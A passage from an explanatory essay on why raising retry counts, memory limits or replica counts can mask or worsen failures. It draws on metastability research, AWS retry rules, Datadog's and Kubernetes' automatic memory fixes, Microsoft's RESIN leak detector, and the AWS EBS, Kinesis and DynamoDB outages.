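| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, the client eventually sent about 20,000 attempts a second, three times the normal rate, but only about 600 requests a second succeeded. The researchers kept the run going for 500 seconds to check for a late recovery, and there was none.

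They published one run for each setting, so the exact boundary between 78% and 80% may be partly chance. Still, it seems clear that a very small difference in the trigger separated a brief dip from a lasting outage. A team can therefore run for a long time with a dangerous retry count and survive many faults, and an agent that examines this record will find no sign of a problem. The experiment also gives a reason to respond quickly, since ending the trigger one second earlier prevented the failure.

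Another of their experiments used a web application with a cache. Raising the request timeout from 1 second to 2 made it less vulnerable at every traffic level, because more of the database's answers arrived in time to refill the cache, but it also delayed the detection of failed requests. In a third experiment, more memory also helped a program that garbage collection slowed down. Raising a limit can therefore make a metastable failure less likely if it weakens the loop, but raising the retry count strengthens the loop.

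### Predicting the tipping point

Testing real systems to find such boundaries is slow, because a single load test can take a day or more to set up. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that Amazon uses to look for these boundaries in advance. An engineer writes a short model of a service, with its queues, timeouts and retries. A mathematical version of the model finds the risky settings in seconds. A simulation then checks those settings in minutes, and an imitation service on real servers checks them in hours. Finally, the engineer tests the real system.

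Their example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Callers time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. In the simulation, traffic rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server stays stuck for the remaining half hour, at half its normal capacity. If the queue can hold only 35, the server recovers.

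At 10 requests per second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, but callers give up after 5. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so every request that enters it gets an answer in time. The shorter queue rejects more requests during the surge, and an agent that counts rejections might well enlarge it, which would remove the rejections but create the conditions for a lasting failure.

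*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, analyses a busier server. It can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a 9-second timeout and three retries. After a 200-second spike to 20 requests a second, the simulated server was still stuck 600 seconds later. Without retries, the standard model of such a queue has no metastable state. A backlog of 100 requests would shrink by 0.5 a second on average and be gone in a little over three minutes.

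Throttling the traffic to 8 requests a second let the simulated server recover quickly. The guaranteed safe load is only 10 / 4 = 2.5, so the guaranteed limit can be much lower than necessary. The difference probably comes from the length of the queue, because the spike left only about 100 requests waiting, or 10 seconds of work, which is just over the timeout. Engineers who act before the queue has grown far may need to drop much less traffic. Alvaro and colleagues also proved that a full queue in their model eventually drains, so "stuck" here means stuck for much longer than a company can tolerate. The expected time to drain rises steeply as the queue gets longer.

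The more recent *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual focus on overload and locates the fault in how components interact. Each component reacts to a shock in a way that would steady it on its own, but its reaction unsettles another. For example, a caller retries to protect its own requests, and a server clears its own queue by answering all requests in the order they arrive, but together they can keep each other overloaded. Some of the failures examined in the paper involve no lasting overload, including one at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

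Farahbakhsh and colleagues model a retry storm with a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30, from callers that retry every four steps until they get an answer. After a long enough surge, the server spends much of its time answering retries of requests it has already served. The researchers consider dropping traffic, the usual remedy, a poor one. In their model, lengthening the wait after each retry eliminates the failure. Serving first attempts before retries works even better because it adds no delay, but the server must be able to tell the two apart, for instance from a label that callers attach to each request. The model has a single server and an unlimited queue, so I would treat this design as promising but not yet as a proven replacement for dropping traffic.

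### Backoff, jitter, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers have four standard ways to make retries safer. AWS builds three of them into its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programs use to call its services. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes the current rules, which AWS says became the default on November 10, 2026.

With exponential backoff, the caller waits longer before each retry. The SDKs calculate the wait as

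delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, base × 2^n)

where n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for brief faults and 1 second when a service has rejected a request for exceeding a rate limit. With the default of three attempts, the two waits after a brief fault add up to about 75 milliseconds on average.

Backoff gives a fault time to pass before the next attempt, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts if the fault persists. In the example with 600 requests a second, callers that make four attempts still generate 2,400 a second once the outage outlasts their waits. Backoff works better in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model because its callers never stop retrying, so longer waits do lower the rate. Real systems usually cap the wait, and callers that reach the cap keep retrying at a constant rate, so Amazon also limits the number of retries.

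Jitter, the random factor in the formula, keeps callers that failed together from all retrying at the same moment. It spreads the retries only over the length of the wait, and it doesn't reduce their number. If 1,000 callers fail at once and each retries at a random time within 50 milliseconds, the service still receives retries at a rate of 20,000 a second during that period.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Goh (2018), in a talk to reliability engineers, gave the example of letting retries make up at most 10% of all outgoing requests, which would hold demand in the earlier example at 667 (the 660 in the table counts the 10% against first attempts only). A budget can't prevent overload when first attempts alone nearly fill a service's capacity. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a 10% budget, the safe load is about 909 first attempts a second. Budgets at several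 layers multiply, so five layers with 10% each can increase the load by a factor of at most 1.1^5, or 1.61, compared with 243 for three attempts at each layer.

The SDKs track their retry budget as a bucket of 500 tokens. Each retry after a brief fault removes 14 tokens, and a successful retry puts those tokens back. A request that succeeds the first time adds one token. When the bucket is empty, the SDK stops retrying and returns the error at once, but it still sends the first attempt of each new request.

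AWS says the bucket starts to drain at a failure rate of about 22%. That figure follows from its rules if each attempt fails independently. But when the same requests fail on all three attempts, each one uses 28 tokens, and replacing them takes 28 requests that succeed on the first attempt. The bucket then drains once more than 1 request in 29 fails, or about 3.4%. It therefore restricts retries at a lower failure rate when faults are persistent, which is when retries help least.

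In a complete outage, a full bucket allows 35 retries. If an agent raised the maximum from three attempts to ten, the client would still get only 35, so the bucket largely cancels the effect of the change. However, each client normally has its own bucket, so 10,000 clients could still send 350,000 retries between them. A raised maximum would also persist, because according to AWS, programs that set their own number of attempts keep it under the new defaults.

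A circuit breaker stops all calls to a downstream service when errors pass a threshold, and later lets some through to test whether the service has recovered. It can stop a retry loop completely because it blocks first attempts as well as retries. But blocking every call can also turn a partial failure into a full one, for example by cutting off a whole database when one part of it fails. Amazon's engineers prefer token buckets because circuit breakers add a second operating mode that is hard to test and can make recovery take much longer.

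O'Reilly's *Handling Overload* points out that rejecting a request can take a server almost as much work as answering it, if the answer is a simple lookup in memory. Goh therefore recommends that callers hold back some of their requests when a server is rejecting many of them.

### When another attempt is right

Retries are right for faults that are brief and independent, such as a lost network packet or one bad server among many. If attempts fail independently 10% of the time, allowing a fourth attempt reduces the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.01%. In a complete outage, the same change raises demand from three times the normal level to four. An agent can often tell which situation it is in by checking how often earlier retries succeeded. If most second attempts succeed, the faults are probably brief, but if second attempts fail as often as first attempts, more retries will mainly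 add load.

The operation must also be safe to repeat. After a timeout, the caller has no answer, but the server may have done the work anyway. A retry could then charge a card twice, though repeating a request to read a page is harmless. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Amazon makes its command for renting new servers idempotent by letting the caller attach a token, which the service uses to detect repeats of the same request.

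Some errors should not be retried, such as a server's rejection of a malformed request. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) examines 70 retry-related incidents in eight open-source Java programs and attributes about a third of them to wrong decisions about whether to retry. An agent that only raises the retry count leaves such a mistake in place and multiplies its effect.

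### Amazon EC2, October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, a bug in the software that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses deleted the address of the service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Programs couldn't connect to the database until engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers, took more than eleven hours after that to recover fully, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*.

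EC2's management system keeps a lease on every physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control. To keep the lease, it must check the server every few minutes, and the check depends on the DynamoDB database. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases gradually expired. Rented servers that were already running kept working normally, but EC2 can't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

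When DynamoDB returned, the management system began renewing the leases. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the system queued them again. It was now busy but making no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse", and the queue of repeated work kept the failure going after its trigger had gone.

AWS hasn't published the sizes involved, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the system can renew 1,000 leases a minute, works on all the expired leases at the same time, and allows 5 minutes for each renewal. With 4,000 expired leases, it renews them all in 4 minutes. With 20,000, each renewal runs a fifth as fast and would take 20 minutes, so they all time out after 5 minutes and the system starts over with none renewed.

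The engineers had no set procedure for this, and several of their attempts to fix it failed. At 4:14 a.m. they throttled incoming work and began restarting selected machines in the management system. The restarts emptied the queues, so the remaining renewals could finish in time. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. In the invented example, the equivalent is renewing 4,000 leases at a time, which takes 20 minutes in total.

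The system retried by design, which had presumably worked well whenever only a few leases expired. The case is evidence that repeated work can prolong an overload. Nobody had raised a retry count, so it isn't an example of an agent or an engineer making a bad limit increase.

A higher retry count would have been useless, because the system was already requeuing failed work. A longer time limit might have helped. In the invented example, a 25-minute limit would have let all 20,000 renewals finish in one pass. But the engineers would have had to know how long a full pass takes, and a permanently longer limit could delay the discovery of machines that really have failed.

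Customers who tried to start servers first received "insufficient capacity" errors, although the machines existed and only lacked leases. Later they received "request limit exceeded" errors, which came from the throttling that was helping EC2 recover. A customer's agent that responded to either error by retrying more often would have added to the requests AWS was trying to limit.

Recovery also moved the overload to another system. Once servers could start again, the system that sent out their network settings had a large backlog. From 6:21 a.m., new servers started but had to wait for their network connections. Delays returned to normal at 10:36 a.m., the engineers began to relax the throttles at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m.

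Afterwards AWS set out to fix the bug in the address software, add protections against incorrect addresses and put a speed limit on its load balancers. For EC2, it is building tests of the lease system's recovery at scale. It is also improving the throttle in the systems that distribute EC2's data, so that they accept less new work as their queues grow.

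## More memory for a leaking program: the automatic memory-limit fix

Unlike extra retries, which immediately add load to other services, extra memory usually does no visible harm for hours or days. If the program is leaking, that delay is the main danger, because the failure returns after people have stopped looking for its cause. Companies already sell tools that raise memory limits automatically, and Datadog, which makes monitoring software, documents one in detail.

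### Datadog's fix for an out-of-memory kill

When the platform kills a container for exceeding its memory limit, Kubernetes reports the error "OOMKilled" (OOM stands for "out of memory"). Datadog's *Bits Remediation* lists this among six Kubernetes errors that the company's AI agent, Bits, can analyse. Bits explains the probable cause and recommends next steps. If a higher limit looks like the answer, the fix goes as follows:

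1. The user enters a new memory limit.
2. The user selects the code repository that holds the service's configuration and reviews the proposed change.
3. Bits finds the file that sets the limit and edits it, and the user checks that it found the right one.
4. The user tells Bits to open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

A person therefore chooses the memory limit and looks at the change twice before a pull request is opened. Datadog offers the automated part as a preview.

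Datadog advises setting the new memory limit "higher than what your container normally uses". *Troubleshoot and resolve Kubernetes issues with AI-powered guided remediation*, a post by Hsiao, Rittman and Ilichev on the company's blog, suggests first comparing past memory use with the old limit. Its example pull request doubles a limit from 10 to 20 MiB (mebibytes, each slightly more than a million bytes).

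This is good advice for a healthy program, but a leaking program has no normal level of memory use. If it starts at 400 MiB and climbs steadily until the platform kills it at 512 MiB, its average use is 456 MiB. With a limit of 1,024 MiB, the average rises to 712 MiB. Each increase therefore raises the "normal" use that the next increase is based on.

*Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, by Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan, describes another preview product, in which Bits can raise the memory limit by itself. Each team sets guardrails, or rules about where Bits may act and when it needs approval. In one example, Bits may raise a checkout service's memory limit on its own in staging (a rehearsal copy of the system) but needs approval in production. After approval, it can change the running system directly and open a pull request to make the change permanent.

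If a team approves the same kind of fix several times, Bits suggests a guardrail that would let it apply the fix without approval next time and report it as a low-priority issue. Ten approvals for ten different services may only mean that the team sets its limits too low, but a second approval for the same service, with no increase in traffic, is a warning sign of a leak. A limit that was just too low should need only one correction. A team that automates this fix would benefit from counting the memory increases for each service.

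Datadog also lets users ask Bits to verify that an issue is resolved. In the documented example, Bits marks the issue as resolved because the monitor has returned to "OK". A slow leak would pass this check, as it would with Google's AI Operator.

### The Vertical Pod Autoscaler

Kubernetes users can automate the same change without an AI agent. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), an add-on that adjusts a container's memory to its measured use. The VPA sets the memory request, which is the amount Kubernetes reserves for the container when it chooses a machine. By default, it changes the memory limit in proportion. *Examples*, a page of the VPA's documentation, describes a container with a 1 GB request and a 2 GB limit. If the VPA raises the request to 2 GB, the limit becomes 4 GB.

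After an out-of-memory kill, the VPA calculates a new recommendation from u, the memory in use at the time:

recommendation = max(u + 100 MiB, 1.2 × u)

Below 500 MiB, the rule adds 100 MiB. Above that, it adds 20%. Administrators can change both numbers.

They can also set an optional maximum, `maxAllowed`, above which the VPA never recommends a value. The sample configuration sets it to 2 GiB. Because the maximum applies to the recommended request, a container whose limit is twice its request could still get a limit of 4 GiB. Kubernetes also enforces stricter memory caps, which are covered later.

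The VPA applies increases without human approval in its automatic modes and only displays recommendations in another mode. Its rule uses only the amount of memory at the time of the kill, so it can't distinguish a program that needed more memory from one that was leaking it.

### Telling a low limit from a leak

*RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two forms of memory leak. In one, the program loses track of memory and can no longer release it. In the other, it keeps a reference to data it will never use again. Languages such as Java, which automatically free memory the program no longer references, prevent the first form but not the second.

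The clearest difference between a leak and a low limit is the slope of memory use under steady traffic. A healthy program's memory rises after it starts and then levels off, while a leaking program's memory keeps rising. Here are two invented programs, both with a limit of 1,024 MiB:

| Hours since start | Healthy program that needs 600 MiB | Program that leaks 20 MiB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 MiB | 420 MiB |
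| 6 | 600 MiB | 520 MiB |
| 12 | 600 MiB | 640 MiB |
| 24 | 600 MiB | 880 MiB |

With the old limit of 512 MiB, the platform would kill both programs. It would kill the healthy one within an hour of every start, before its memory use could level off. A temporary increase is therefore a reasonable test, as long as somebody checks the memory graph afterwards. Over six hours of steady traffic, the leaking program's memory would grow by 120 MiB, while the healthy one's would not grow. If traffic follows a daily cycle, comparing the same hour on successive days is better.

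The slope isn't always conclusive. A cache can take days to fill before its memory use levels off, and some leaks grow in steps. Lou and colleagues studied 51 real leaks at Microsoft and found steady growth in 63% of them. Most of the others grew only when the faulty part of the program ran, or in a few large jumps, so a six-hour test could miss them.

An AI diagnosis can also stop at the out-of-memory kill without reaching its cause. The monitoring company Coroot switched on a memory leak in a test application and asked its AI tool what was wrong. According to Coroot's *Recommendation Service Memory Leak*, the tool found the right service and the repeated kills, then suggested raising the memory limit. Coroot noted that this doesn't address the leak. This single test used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so it illustrates the mistake but is little evidence of how often current agents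 make it. In the benchmarks discussed later, agents also blamed memory for failures that had other causes.

### How long a higher limit lasts

If a program starts at M₀, leaks g per hour and has a limit of L, it runs for

t = (L − M₀) / g

hours before the platform kills it. The leaking program in the table starts at 400 MiB and leaks 20 MiB an hour, so with a limit of 512 MiB it lasts (512 − 400) / 20 = 5.6 hours. A new release restarts the program and returns it to 400 MiB.

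| Memory limit | Time until the kill | Kills in a week without releases | Kills with a release every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 MiB | 5.6 hours | 30 | 4 a day |
| 1,024 MiB | 31.2 hours | 5 | none |
| 2,048 MiB | 82.4 hours | 2 | none |

With daily releases and a limit of 1,024 MiB, the program never uses more than 880 MiB. The leak is still there, but it causes no errors or alerts. A week without releases, such as a holiday freeze, exposes it on the second day.

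A team that releases only on working days would notice sooner. If the last release of the week goes out at 5 p.m. on Friday, the program with 1,024 MiB dies shortly after midnight on Saturday night and again on Monday morning. With 2,048 MiB, it keeps running through an ordinary weekend, but over a long weekend it first dies at about 3:24 a.m. on Tuesday.

Some teams do release this often. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) observed a team that deployed to production 232 times in 126 days, nearly twice a day on average. If each deployment restarts a program, a leak has only about half a day to grow.

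Heavier traffic can also expose a hidden leak. At 20 requests a second, a leak of 20 MiB an hour is only about 290 bytes per request. Suppose a sale doubles the traffic for a whole day, one of the busiest of the year. The leak grows to 40 MiB an hour, and a program with a 1,024 MiB limit is killed after 15.6 hours, before the next daily release.

The VPA could hide this leak without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose that the request equals the limit, the team releases every 24 hours, and each new limit takes effect at the next restart. Applying only the rule for out-of-memory kills, the VPA would raise the limit as follows:

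| Kill | Hours since the first release | New limit | Time until the next kill, without a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.6 | 614 MiB | 10.7 hours |
| Second | 16.3 | 737 MiB | 16.9 hours |
| Third | 40.9 | 885 MiB | 24.2 hours |

After the third increase, the program lasts about 14 minutes longer than the gap between releases, so the kills stop. The real VPA also considers the container's past memory use, so its values would differ. With a `maxAllowed` of 800 MiB, both the kills and the warning would have continued.

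Replicas that start together also tend to fail together. Suppose ten replicas start at the same time, each with 1,024 MiB and a share of the traffic within 1% of the average. The first fails after 30.9 hours and the last after 31.5, so all ten fail within about 37 minutes. If each takes ten minutes to restart and refill its caches, two or three will typically be down at any moment during that period. The remaining replicas then receive more requests and leak faster. Restarting the replicas one at a time before they reach the limit would avoid this.

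### Many servers at once: Amazon, October 2012

A memory leak caused a large outage on October 22, 2012, in Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks for rented servers. Nobody had raised a memory limit, but the outage shows how a slow leak can go unnoticed for days and then exhaust many machines at about the same time.

AWS (2012) traced the leak to a reporting program that ran on every EBS storage server and sent maintenance data to a group of collection servers. The week before, engineers had replaced a collection server that failed, but the new address didn't reach all of Amazon's internal address servers, so some storage servers kept trying to contact the dead machine. A bug made the reporting program leak a little memory as it kept trying. The missing reports set off no alarm because the data wasn't urgent and the system was designed to tolerate gaps in it.

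AWS monitored the total memory use of each storage server. But these servers normally use all their available memory to handle customers' data, so it was hard to choose an alarm threshold, and the alarm never fired. Measuring each program's memory would have been more useful, because the reporting program's share was growing while the total looked normal.

By 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, some virtual disks had slowed down or stopped working. The system began moving work from the failing servers to healthy ones, but so many servers had run out of memory that it couldn't find enough of them. By about 11 a.m. a large number of disks were stuck. At 11:10 the engineers slowed the automatic moves, which reduced the load, and by 11:35 many disks were recovering.

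The surge of recovery activity made the cause harder to find. The engineers identified the leak at 3:10 p.m., more than five hours after the first symptoms, and began freeing the memory that the reporting program had taken. Nearly all the affected disks were working again by 4:15.

Afterwards AWS prepared a fix for the leak, added an alarm for it, and began to monitor the memory of each process. It also planned limits to stop low-priority programs from taking too much. Under a tight limit, the reporting program would probably have been killed repeatedly, but its data could wait, and the storage service would have kept its memory. An agent that responded to those kills by raising the limit would have removed this protection. Memory limits protect the other programs on a machine, so it makes sense to check what else runs there before raising one.

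### Detecting leaks: Microsoft's RESIN

Lou and colleagues cite the 2012 outage as an example of monitoring that missed a leak. Their system, RESIN, has looked for leaks in the software that runs Microsoft's Azure cloud since late 2018. It covers millions of machines, more than 600 programs, and parts of the operating system.

A fixed threshold works poorly at this scale. If it is low, busy but healthy programs set it off, and if it is high, it misses slow leaks. RESIN relies instead on the number of machines, because differences in workload tend to cancel out across a large fleet, while a leak in a new release pushes memory up on many machines. It works in four steps:

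1. It measures the memory of every program on every machine every five minutes and reduces the measurements to hourly averages.
2. For each program, it counts the machines on which the program uses at least 50 MB, at least 100 MB and so on, up to 50 GB.
3. It compares these counts over the last five days with the ten days before. A count more than three standard deviations above the earlier average is suspicious.
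4. It looks for individual processes with a sustained rise and records which parts of the program allocated memory that is still in use.

The fourth step gives developers a place to start. In 11 of the 14 cases that the researchers followed closely, developers used these reports directly to find the cause.

Until the developers have a fix, RESIN limits the harm by restarting processes or machines. It chooses the smallest restart that should work, from a single process to a whole machine, and restarts only processes on an approved list. Half of the process restarts took 1.6 seconds or less, while a typical machine restart took about four minutes. A planned restart has a clear advantage over raising a leaking program's memory limit, because it frees the memory at a time the operator can choose. A restart also erases evidence of the leak, so RESIN waits until it has finished recording allocations.

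Over 14 months in 2020 and 2021, RESIN reported 564 suspected leaks, and developers resolved 291 of them. Seven of the 291 were false alarms, typically caused by a new feature or configuration that made memory use rise and then level off, as in the healthy program above. The researchers found only four leaks that RESIN had missed or detected too late. On past data, RESIN had fewer false alarms and fewer missed leaks than any of four fixed-threshold rules.

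Low-memory restarts of customers' virtual machines fell by a factor of 41 between September 2020 and September 2021. Failures to start new virtual machines for lack of memory fell by a factor of 10 over a similar period. Both figures had already been falling and there was no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. The low rate of false alarms is stronger evidence that the detection works, although developers left nearly half of the reports unresolved.

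Lou and colleagues think that RESIN partly explains the unresolved reports. Its automatic restarts make a potentially severe leak look harmless, so busy developers put off fixing it. They did not measure this effect, but the Gmail engineers also worried that an automated workaround would delay the real fix. Raising a memory limit automatically should have the same effect, and without a leak report, developers have no open ticket to return to.

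One of the leaks RESIN detected began with a change to a timeout. A program had been waiting indefinitely for changes to its configuration file, which blocked restarts, so developers limited the wait to 5 seconds. The program then wrongly registered a new notification request after each wait, over 17,000 times a day, and the operating system set aside a little more memory for each one. The leaked memory belonged to the operating system and the program's own memory use stayed modest, so raising the program's memory limit would not have helped.

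### When more memory helps

Huang and colleagues, whose retry experiments appeared in the previous section, also give evidence for adding memory. They studied a service at Twitter that slowed down during a load test and stayed slow after traffic fell, until operators restarted it. Garbage collection, in which a program's runtime system finds data the program no longer needs and frees the memory, helped keep the service slow. More waiting requests meant more data to search and less free memory, so garbage collection took more processor time. The service then answered requests more slowly, which made the queue longer.

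The researchers reproduced this with a small Java program in which each request used about 1 MB. They stalled the program for different lengths of time at different traffic levels, then checked whether it recovered. Raising the maximum size of the heap, the memory area that the garbage collector manages, from 256 MB to 384 MB let the program survive longer stalls and higher traffic, but a long enough stall could still leave it stuck. Twitter's engineers had also raised the maximum heap size in response to similar incidents.

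In this case, the extra memory addressed part of the cause, because the shortage of memory was slowing the program down. Brooker cites published measurements showing that, with some garbage collectors, the same work needed up to 70% more processing as memory ran short. A leaking Java program may therefore slow down well before the platform kills it, and a higher limit would speed it up for a while as well as delay the kill.

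The experiment changed the heap size, but the container's memory stayed at 1 GB. These are separate settings, so an agent that raises only the container's limit may leave such a program as short of memory as before.

More memory can also be a reasonable mitigation when a program uses memory wastefully but doesn't leak. In one of the incidents Pinto describes, a marketing system loaded an audience of customers into memory all at once, and the platform repeatedly killed all five replicas. The engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which correctly identified the cause. The quick fix raised the memory limit from 2 to 4 GiB and added processor time. The kills stopped, and the next fault, a database lock that timed out, became visible.

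By the end of the study, the team had not shipped the proper repair, which was to process the audience in smaller pieces. The database had grown from about 330,000 customers in July to 587,000 in November. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of customers, 4 GiB will last at most about five months after 2 GiB stopped being enough.

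## Adding servers that broke the service: Amazon Kinesis, November 2020

An extra replica opens its own connections and sends its own requests, so it affects the other replicas and the services they all depend on, while extra memory mostly affects the program that receives it. Many of the resources that replicas share have limits, and a service can run close to a limit for a long time before anyone notices.

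Amazon's Kinesis service hit such a cap on November 25, 2020. Kinesis takes in continuous streams of data, such as logs or readings from household devices, and delivers them to other programs for processing. Early that morning AWS added a fairly small number of servers, and Kinesis then malfunctioned for about 17 hours. The Stack (2020) reported that Ring doorbells and Roomba robot vacuum cleaners stopped working. The first alarms came only after the change, so AWS had not added the servers as an emergency measure. An agent that added the same servers to clear an alert would still have hit the same cap.

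### One thread for every other server

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), Kinesis has back-end clusters that process streams and a front-end fleet of many thousands of servers that authenticates callers, enforces rate limits and passes each request to the right cluster. To route requests, each front-end server keeps a map of which cluster holds which part of each stream. It builds the map partly from messages exchanged with all the other front-end servers, and it runs a separate thread for each of them.

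Housley's *Threading and Concurrency in Data Processing* explains that the operating system gives each thread a short turn on the processor and saves its state to memory between turns. The operating system also limits the number of threads.

In a fleet of N servers, each one needs

threads per server = (N − 1) + c

where c is the number of threads it uses for other work. AWS hasn't published the real figures, so suppose that the limit is 6,000 and c is 500. With 5,400 servers, each runs 5,399 + 500 = 5,899 threads. Adding 150 servers, less than 3% of the fleet, raises this to 5,549 + 500 = 6,049. All 5,550 servers are now over the limit, including those that had worked for months.

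Adding replicas normally reduces the load on each one. Here, each server's share of the requests fell slightly, but its number of threads rose. Jones (2020), in *Lessons from the AWS Kinesis Outage*, notes that the total number of threads grows with the square of the number of servers, and recommends close monitoring of any resource that grows faster than the system. Adding a few servers first would not have revealed the problem. In the invented fleet, for example, the first 101 new servers fit under the limit.

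AWS started adding servers at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time and finished at 3:47. Existing servers can take up to an hour to detect new ones. The first alarms fired at 5:15, almost an hour and a half after the work was complete. An agent that checked for side effects after 30 minutes would probably have found none.

### Why the engineers left the thread limit alone

The engineers suspected the new servers early on, but some of the errors looked unrelated and seemed likely to continue even if the servers were removed. They began removing them as a precaution and kept investigating. By 7:51 they had a short list of possible causes. They thought a memory shortage was the most likely, but this turned out to be wrong.

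Every likely repair involved changing each front-end server's configuration and restarting it. AWS expected a wrong choice to double the recovery time, because the engineers would have to restart the whole fleet again. They spent almost two more hours on the diagnosis and confirmed at 9:39 that the servers had exceeded the thread limit. Servers over the limit could not finish building their maps, so they could not route requests.

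By then the engineers had also finished removing the new servers, which brought the number of threads back under the limit. If they had then given every server more memory and restarted the fleet, Kinesis would probably have recovered, and they could easily have concluded that a lack of memory had caused the outage. The next expansion would then have caused the same outage again.

Once the engineers knew the cause, they decided against the obvious limit increase, allowing more threads, because they hadn't tested a higher limit. Each thread uses some memory and processor time, so servers with many more threads might have failed in a new way partway through the restart of the production fleet. The engineers also didn't need the increase, since the fleet had run normally at its previous size.

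Removing the new servers was not enough to end the outage, because the remaining servers still had unusable maps and had to be restarted. The restart was slow because a front-end server uses the same resources to build its map and to answer requests. If too many servers had come back too quickly, they would have answered slowly, and the system might have marked them unhealthy and removed them again, so AWS could add only a few hundred an hour. The first group took traffic at 10:07 a.m., errors fell steadily from noon, and Kinesis was back to normal at 10:23 p.m. In the invented fleet, restarting 5,400 servers at 450 an hour takes 12 hours.

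The engineers sped up the restart somewhat by having the servers fetch map data from a central store instead of from one another. Jones estimates that if the whole fleet could have restarted in one hour, the outage would have lasted about 5 hours instead of 17. An agent that changes the number of replicas should therefore know how to reverse the change and how long it takes to recover from a mistake.

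### Cognito and Lambda: more room for a backlog

Amazon Cognito, which handles logins for other companies' apps, also failed, although it used Kinesis only to analyse how customers called it. Each Cognito web server buffers its call records locally when Kinesis is slow or briefly unavailable, so a short Kinesis outage should not affect logins. This outage lasted long enough to trigger an undiscovered bug in the buffering code. The web servers began to block on their backlogged buffers, and many users could not log in.

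Early in the outage, the Cognito team added capacity to buffer more calls to Kinesis. This reduced errors at first, but by 7:01 a.m. they had risen sharply. Meanwhile, the team was working on a change to make Cognito less dependent on Kinesis. They began deploying it at 10:15 a.m., and errors started to fall. By 12:15 p.m. there were far fewer, and at 2:18 p.m. Cognito was working normally, eight hours before Kinesis was.

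Adding servers during an outage may delay full buffers only briefly. Suppose that 100 web servers would fill their buffers in 60 minutes, and that the team adds 50 more servers after 30 minutes. The original servers have half their space left and now receive two-thirds as many records each, so the remaining space lasts 45 minutes instead of 30. Their buffers fill after 75 minutes, 15 minutes later than they would have without the new servers. To get through a 17-hour outage, the team would have needed about 17 times as many servers from the start.

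Adding capacity was still a sensible mitigation, because it helped some users for a while and the team kept working on a better repair. An agent that closed the incident when the errors first fell would have missed the second, larger rise. Afterwards AWS changed the web servers so that Kinesis errors no longer exhaust their buffers. Jones thinks Cognito would have been better off without the buffer, because it would have discarded the records and carried on. Code that runs only during failures gets little testing, so bugs in it are easy to miss.

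AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, had a similar problem with memory. Each run produces measurements for CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which depends on Kinesis. When CloudWatch stopped accepting measurements, the Lambda machines held them in memory. From 6:15 a.m., an hour after the first alarms, this backlog left the machines short of memory, and more runs failed. Engineers relieved the shortage at 10:36 a.m.

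On a memory graph, this backlog would look much like a leak. More memory would have delayed the failures, but CloudWatch did not begin to recover until 5:47 p.m., twelve and a half hours after its trouble started. If the backlog grew steadily, the machines would have needed about twelve times the memory it filled in the first hour. An agent that looked only at the Lambda machines could not have found the cause, because it was two services away.

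CloudWatch's failure also left customers' automation short of measurements, as in the DynamoDB outage of 2015. Its alarms switched to a state called "INSUFFICIENT_DATA", which means there is too little data to tell whether a service is healthy or failing. An agent that waits for an alarm to stop must not count this state as success. AWS later gave CloudWatch its own store of the last three hours of measurements, so autoscalers can still read recent data if Kinesis fails.

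### Larger servers, a higher limit or smaller groups

Two of AWS's repairs were also increases. It moved to fewer, larger servers and planned to finish testing a higher thread limit. It also added alarms on thread use and set out to make restarts much faster, partly by moving the maps to a dedicated set of servers. It planned to give CloudWatch and a few other large AWS services a separate front-end fleet. The most far-reaching repair was to split the front end into cells, which are independent copies of a service that each handle part of the work. AWS had started this before the outage but had not finished.

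The invented fleet of 5,400 servers shows what the main repairs achieve:

| Repair | Threads per server | Possible growth before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,899 | 2% |
| Half as many servers, each twice as large | 3,699 | 85% |
| Thread limit doubled to 12,000 | 5,899 | 113% |
| Ten cells of 540 servers | 1,039 | unlimited, if AWS adds cells and keeps their size fixed |

The figures for larger servers assume that each needs twice as many threads for its other work. Larger servers and a higher limit both postpone the problem, which helped because the cells needed more time. Jones thinks larger servers alone would have avoided the outage or at least deferred it. Both increases were reasonable because the engineers knew the cause, planned to test the new limit, set an alarm to warn them before they reached it, and were already working on a lasting repair.

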